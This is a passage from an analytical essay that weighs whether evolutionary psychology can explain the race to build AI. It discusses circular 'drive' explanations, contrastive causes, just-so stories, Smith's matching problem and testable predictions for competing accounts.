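Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes several complaints. If having the power just means that opium reliably causes sleep, the answer repeats the question. If the power is something more, the candidate hasn't said what it is. The candidate also doesn't explain how the power produces sleep.

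Nicolas Malebranche, a seventeenth-century French philosopher, complained that people credited fire with a separate power for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening. Evolutionary accounts of AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose we explain the building of AI by an evolved drive to build, and OpenAI's 11-day pause by an evolved capacity for caution. One of the two will then fit whatever OpenAI does next. To explain its choices, we would have to say in advance when caution will outweigh the drive to build.

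Taylor also sees some merit in the candidate's answer, which at least directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their room. The answer is more useful in comparisons. If Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah, and only Laura had taken opium, then opium's power to cause sleep helps explain the difference. Similarly, "a drive to build" places the cause in human nature rather than in, say, the stock market. That claim could be false, so it has some content, but it only tells us where to look for the cause.

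Scientists later supplied the content that the candidate's answer lacked. Friedrich Sertürner, a German pharmacist, isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and in 1973 Candace Pert and Solomon Snyder showed that it binds to receptors in the brain. Researchers could now identify the cause without watching anyone fall asleep. They could also explain more than sleep, including why naloxone, a drug that blocks these receptors, can revive someone who has taken an opioid overdose.

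An evolved drive explains little unless researchers can identify it by something other than the behaviour they want to explain, and unless it predicts something further. The DRD4 hypothesis met both conditions, because researchers could test people's genes and their love of adventure separately. The evidence mostly went against it. No result could count against a "drive to build" that is inferred only from the fact that people build things.

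### Explaining a change by something that stays the same

Even a real drive can't explain why the AI race began when it did if people had the same drive long before. Lipton's *Making a Difference* offers a general reason. People who ask why something happened often mean why it happened rather than something else, and the right answer depends on that comparison. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought because he is comparing this year with years when it rained. An official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for failing to store food because she is comparing India with other countries that had droughts but no famine. In comparisons like these, a good explanation cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

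By this standard, human nature poorly explains most differences between technological races. Between 1906 and 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty under which they scrapped dozens of ships and mostly stopped building new battleships. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and the navies started building again. People's evolved motives were the same in all three periods. Shared motives also can't explain why the leading AI companies are in the United States and China rather than in Italy.

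Human nature explains why humans build AI and chimpanzees don't, but it is a mistake to offer that explanation in answer to a different question. Taylor retells a joke from the television comedy *Police Squad!* in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from. A forensic scientist replies that billions of years ago the Earth was molten and cooled to form a hard crust. The scientist is right, but the detective still doesn't know who threw the rock.

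A defender of evolutionary accounts can reply that a constant cause is still a cause. Lipton points out that a fire needs both oxygen and a spark. We normally mention only the spark because the oxygen was there all along. Suppose the effort people put into racing equals the strength of their drive multiplied by the reward for winning. If the drive stays at 2 while the reward rises from 1 to 10, effort rises from 2 to 20. The change in reward accounts for the whole increase, but if the drive had been zero, no reward would have started a race.

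The reply is correct, but it only shows that the drive may be necessary. Many other things were necessary too, including electricity and writing.

Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) give a better reply in *Is a Non-evolutionary Psychology Possible?* They argue that evolution doesn't imply constant behaviour. An animal that did the same thing in all circumstances would usually leave few descendants, so selection should produce minds that respond to their surroundings. An evolutionary account can therefore explain a change in behaviour if it specifies which circumstances lead to which behaviour.

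Nettle and Scott-Phillips use obesity to show what happens when an account leaves this out. Researchers have known for decades that the body regulates how much sugar people want. In rich countries, obesity mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, rather than those who can afford to eat whatever they like. Neither fact fits the simple explanation that people have an unregulated appetite for sweet and fatty food because such food used to be scarce. Nettle and Scott-Phillips prefer an account in which appetite and metabolism respond to how plentiful and predictable food is. So even the taste for sugar, a standard example of evolutionary mismatch, explains less by itself than it first appears to.

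A comparable account of AI would identify the conditions that make people race. They might hurry when a rival is close behind, when they are losing, or when coming second is worth nothing. Fernández Domingos and Han's players tended to take more risks when they were behind. Such an account could explain why the race began once more computing power made advanced AI seem achievable. But computing power and competition would then explain most of the timing, and economists would cite both without an evolutionary account.

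The comparison with earlier periods doesn't prove the economists right either. Between 1926 and 2026 people invented computers, investors became willing to put billions of dollars into a single start-up, and China became a rival to the United States in technology. We still have to work out how much each of these changes mattered.

### How easy is it to invent an adaptive story?

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of being too ready to see every trait as an adaptation. Their first example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where the arches supporting the dome leave tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Any dome set on rounded arches produces spandrels, but artists decorated San Marco's so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biological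 traits were also by-products.

They also criticized how biologists defended their explanations. When one adaptive story failed, its author would think of another, and often nobody asked for more than plausibility. Critics call these "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales for children about how the leopard got his spots and the camel his hump.

It is easy to invent an evolutionary story for whatever people do about AI. If they build it, we can say that their boldest ancestors won the best land, but if they had all refused, we could have said that ancestors who were wary of powerful strangers lived longer. Arthur Robson's work on shared risk and the popular story about bold ancestors already lead to opposite conclusions, although both appeal to natural selection. Robson's account is more useful because he worked out the conditions under which his conclusion holds, so others can check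 whether those conditions applied to our ancestors.

*Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* defends the field against the charge that nobody can test its ideas, but accepts that testing them is quite difficult and suggests that evolutionary psychologists should admit this more often. ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible?* lists the evidence they look for before calling a mental ability an adaptation:

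- Ancestors faced a particular problem.
- Solving it would have helped them survive or reproduce.
- People today have an ability that solves that problem in particular.
- Nearly everyone develops the ability, in any environment reasonably like the ancestral one.

The best tests of an evolutionary idea are cases where it predicts something that custom and self-interest don't. In 1891 Edward Westermarck suggested that people who grow up together from early childhood are rarely attracted to each other, which would have discouraged brothers and sisters from having children together. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf later studied marriages in Taiwan in which a family had adopted a young girl and raised her to marry their son. The couple were not related, and their parents wanted the marriage to work. Even so, such couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had grown up apart.

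Curiosity also does fairly well on the list, since it helps foragers and appears in both children and monkeys. This is evidence that curiosity evolved, but not that an urge to build AI did. Nobody has made and then confirmed an evolutionary prediction about AI companies that is as surprising as Westermarck's.

Evolutionary psychologists disagree about basic issues, so defenders of these accounts can't rely on the authority of the field as a whole. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* (Egeland, 2022) describes six such issues, including whether the mind has general problem-solving abilities or only many specialised ones, and whether natural selection acts on groups. Explanations of AI by general intelligence and by selection between groups depend on taking a side in these disputes. The evidence for general intelligence, at least, is good. Egeland cites the well-replicated finding that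 people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) also concludes that experiments often favour general processes over specialised ones.

### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith made a more ambitious objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). She argued that evolutionary psychology as people now practise it is impossible, because researchers can't show that a mechanism in the modern mind is the same one that natural selection favoured in the distant past. She calls this the matching problem.

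Suppose someone claims that an engineer working on AI all night is driven by the same curiosity that once led foragers to explore the next valley. *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith's own summary, published by ProSocial World, sets out what they would have to show. The engineer's psychological mechanism must have the function for which selection favoured the foragers' mechanism. It must have that function because it descends from the foragers' mechanism, not because the engineer learned something similar at school. We must also be able to tell which modern mechanism corresponds to which ancient one.

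Minds don't leave fossils, so it is hard to know what our ancestors' minds were like. Smith objects to inferring this from the problems they faced, because we can divide up those problems however we like. "Escaping predators" could be one problem, or it could be several, such as noticing snakes, outrunning lions and hiding. The same is true of "exploring".

We can't easily match the engineer's behaviour to the forager's either. Both find things out, but behaviours with the same effect can have different causes. If we match them by evolutionary function, we assume what we set out to prove. Matching them by the mechanism that produces them is circular, because we identified the mechanism by the behaviour.

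*Is evolutionary psychology impossible?* answers Smith with one of her own examples. She accepts that selection favoured blinking when something touches the eye because it protects the eye. Part of her evidence is that other mammals and birds do it too. If species that share an ancestor have the same trait, the ancestor probably had it as well. The same method can work for mental traits such as spatial memory and attachment between mothers and infants. By this reasoning, the experiments showing that monkeys are curious strengthen the case that our ancestors were too.

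The reply concedes that this method doesn't work for traits found only in humans, such as language. Scientists can still ask which explanation fits the evidence best, as they do in other fields, and genetic data may eventually help. An explanation that must meet more conditions can also be tested in more ways. These points are a good answer to the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible, but they don't support an account whose defenders haven't tested any of its conditions.

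Nettle and Scott-Phillips instead reply that evolutionary psychologists mainly try to explain how mental mechanisms work, not particular behaviours, and that critics such as Smith confuse the two. They add that almost all psychology is evolutionary, whether psychologists mention evolution or not. For example, anyone who says that vision is for recognising objects and moving around safely already assumes that selection gave it those uses.

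This defence creates a problem for anyone who wants evolution to explain the AI race. If all psychology is evolutionary, then so is an ordinary account in which people build AI for money and prestige, and calling an account "evolutionary" no longer distinguishes it from its rivals. An explanation of how curiosity works also doesn't explain why a company released a particular model in a particular month.

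Smith's objection also affects some accounts of AI much more than others. It is most serious for accounts based on inherited motives and inherited attitudes to risk, which depend on a mechanism from the past still being at work. It also applies to explanations by evolutionary mismatch, which require knowing what the old mechanism was for. Maung's *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* applies the objection to mismatch explanations of mental disorders. The objection hardly affects accounts based on selection between companies, which don't require knowing how Stone Age minds worked.

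### The case for evolutionary explanation

The best defence of the evolutionary accounts is that many of their critics are asking the wrong question. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr explained why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began flying south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass that arrived that day. The ultimate explanation was that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection had favoured those that left. It would be silly to reject this because it doesn't explain why the bird left on the 25th and not the 24th, which the weather explains. Without the ultimate explanation, we wouldn't know why cold weather makes a warbler fly south instead of growing thicker plumage.

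Two years later Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions: how a behaviour works, how it develops during an individual's life, how it helps the animal survive or reproduce, and how it arose over evolutionary history. A complete answer to one doesn't answer the others. For example, a list of an AI founder's incentives doesn't explain why a billionaire minds so much that someone else is richer.

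On this view, the start of the AI race is like the night of 25 August. Chips and investment explain when it began, while evolution explains why a rival's success makes people hurry instead of enjoying the benefits of the rival's work. If so, we should expect people to race in any culture where several groups have a chance at a powerful technology. Explaining one race by the Kaiser's personality and the next by Silicon Valley's culture would then miss what they have in common.

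Evolutionary explanations might also help us predict which remedies will fail. The founders of Israel's kibbutzim, communal farms that shared property, had children sleep in separate houses from their parents. Many parents disliked this, and nearly all kibbutzim had given it up by the end of the 1990s, though by then they were also richer and could afford bigger family homes. If parents' attachment to young children is an adaptation, the founders could have expected resistance. Similarly, if founders of AI companies have an inherited love of rank, asking them not to care who comes first will do little good. Giving them a harmless way to compete for first place might work better.

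This defence shows that ultimate explanation isn't always empty, but it is less successful at showing that evolution explains the AI race. Too few companies and countries are competing to build the most advanced AI for us to judge whether racing is the default across cultures. The records of weapons spreading over thousands of years are better evidence, but we would expect the same records if every society simply reasoned that falling behind was dangerous.

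Evolutionary accounts also lead to much of the same advice as accounts based on ordinary incentives. We don't need natural selection to work out that AI companies won't keep an agreement for long if they can't check on each other. To support an evolutionary account in particular, we need cases in which evolved motives and ordinary incentives would lead people to do different things.

### One test for each account

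The table shows what each account explains, what would count against it, and what it predicts that an explanation based on incentives alone does not. That explanation assumes that people seek money, security and survival, and judge their chances accurately.

| Account | What it addresses | What would count against it | What it predicts that incentives alone do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved intelligence and tool-making | Capacity | Small, isolated groups building up complex technology as fast as large, connected ones | A species that can't build on what others have learned will never make computers, however useful they would be |
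| Evolved motives | Motive, and part of the race | More curious or status-seeking people being no likelier to build AI when pay and other conditions are equal | Builders will give up money to make a discovery or to be first |
| Evolved risk-taking | Risk acceptance | People treating shared and independent risks alike, or being no more overconfident in unfamiliar situations | People will fear a shared disaster more than the same chance of dying alone, and rivals will overrate their own chances |
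| Selection between groups | The race | Careful companies doing as well as careless ones | Companies will copy a successful rival's careless practices even if they think the danger is as great as before |
| "A drive to build", with nothing more said | Apparently all four | Nothing | Nothing |

The evolutionary explanation based on intelligence is the easiest to defend because it covers so little. Its supporters are wrong only when they treat evidence that humans are able to build AI as evidence that they are bound to build it.

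The entry for motives depends on what counts as an incentive. If the pleasure of discovery counts, the account makes no separate prediction, though it may still explain why people have that incentive. If only material rewards count, there is some evidence for the account. A 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern found that, among biologists with several job offers, the jobs that let them do and publish their own research tended to pay less. So some scientists accept lower pay for the chance to do science. But they may have been thinking of their later careers, and the study doesn't show whether the preference is inherited. It also covers biologists in general, most of whom don't do dangerous work.

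A test closer to AI would be to have AI companies agree to share any enormous profits equally. If their leaders kept racing just as hard, with no commercial or military reason to do so, they would probably be racing for rank. If they slowed down, it would mean the money had mattered more to them than rank.

The entry for risk-taking contains two ideas with opposite implications. Robson's idea passes the test for content, but if it is right, people should be especially wary of shared disasters, which would make the behaviour of AI builders harder to explain.

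Overconfidence could help explain the race. To look for it, we could ask the heads of five competing companies how likely their own company is to be first to build superhuman AI. Only one company can be first, so accurate answers should add up to about 100% or less. If each says 50%, the total is 250%, and they must be overconfident as a group, even though we can't yet tell which of them are wrong. A high total wouldn't show that overconfidence evolved, because investors prefer founders who sound sure of themselves and may have picked the overconfident ones.

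Of the four accounts, only selection between groups acts on something that can change within a few years, so it is best placed to explain why companies behave differently from one year to the next. Its prediction is hard to test because a rival's success gives a company something to copy and also changes what the company can gain. When Google rushed to release a chatbot after ChatGPT became popular, it may have been copying a practice that seemed to work, or it may have calculated that it would lose too much by being cautious. We could begin to tell these explanations apart if we had records of the options Google's managers considered, and of how dangerous they thought a release would be, before and after ChatGPT appeared.
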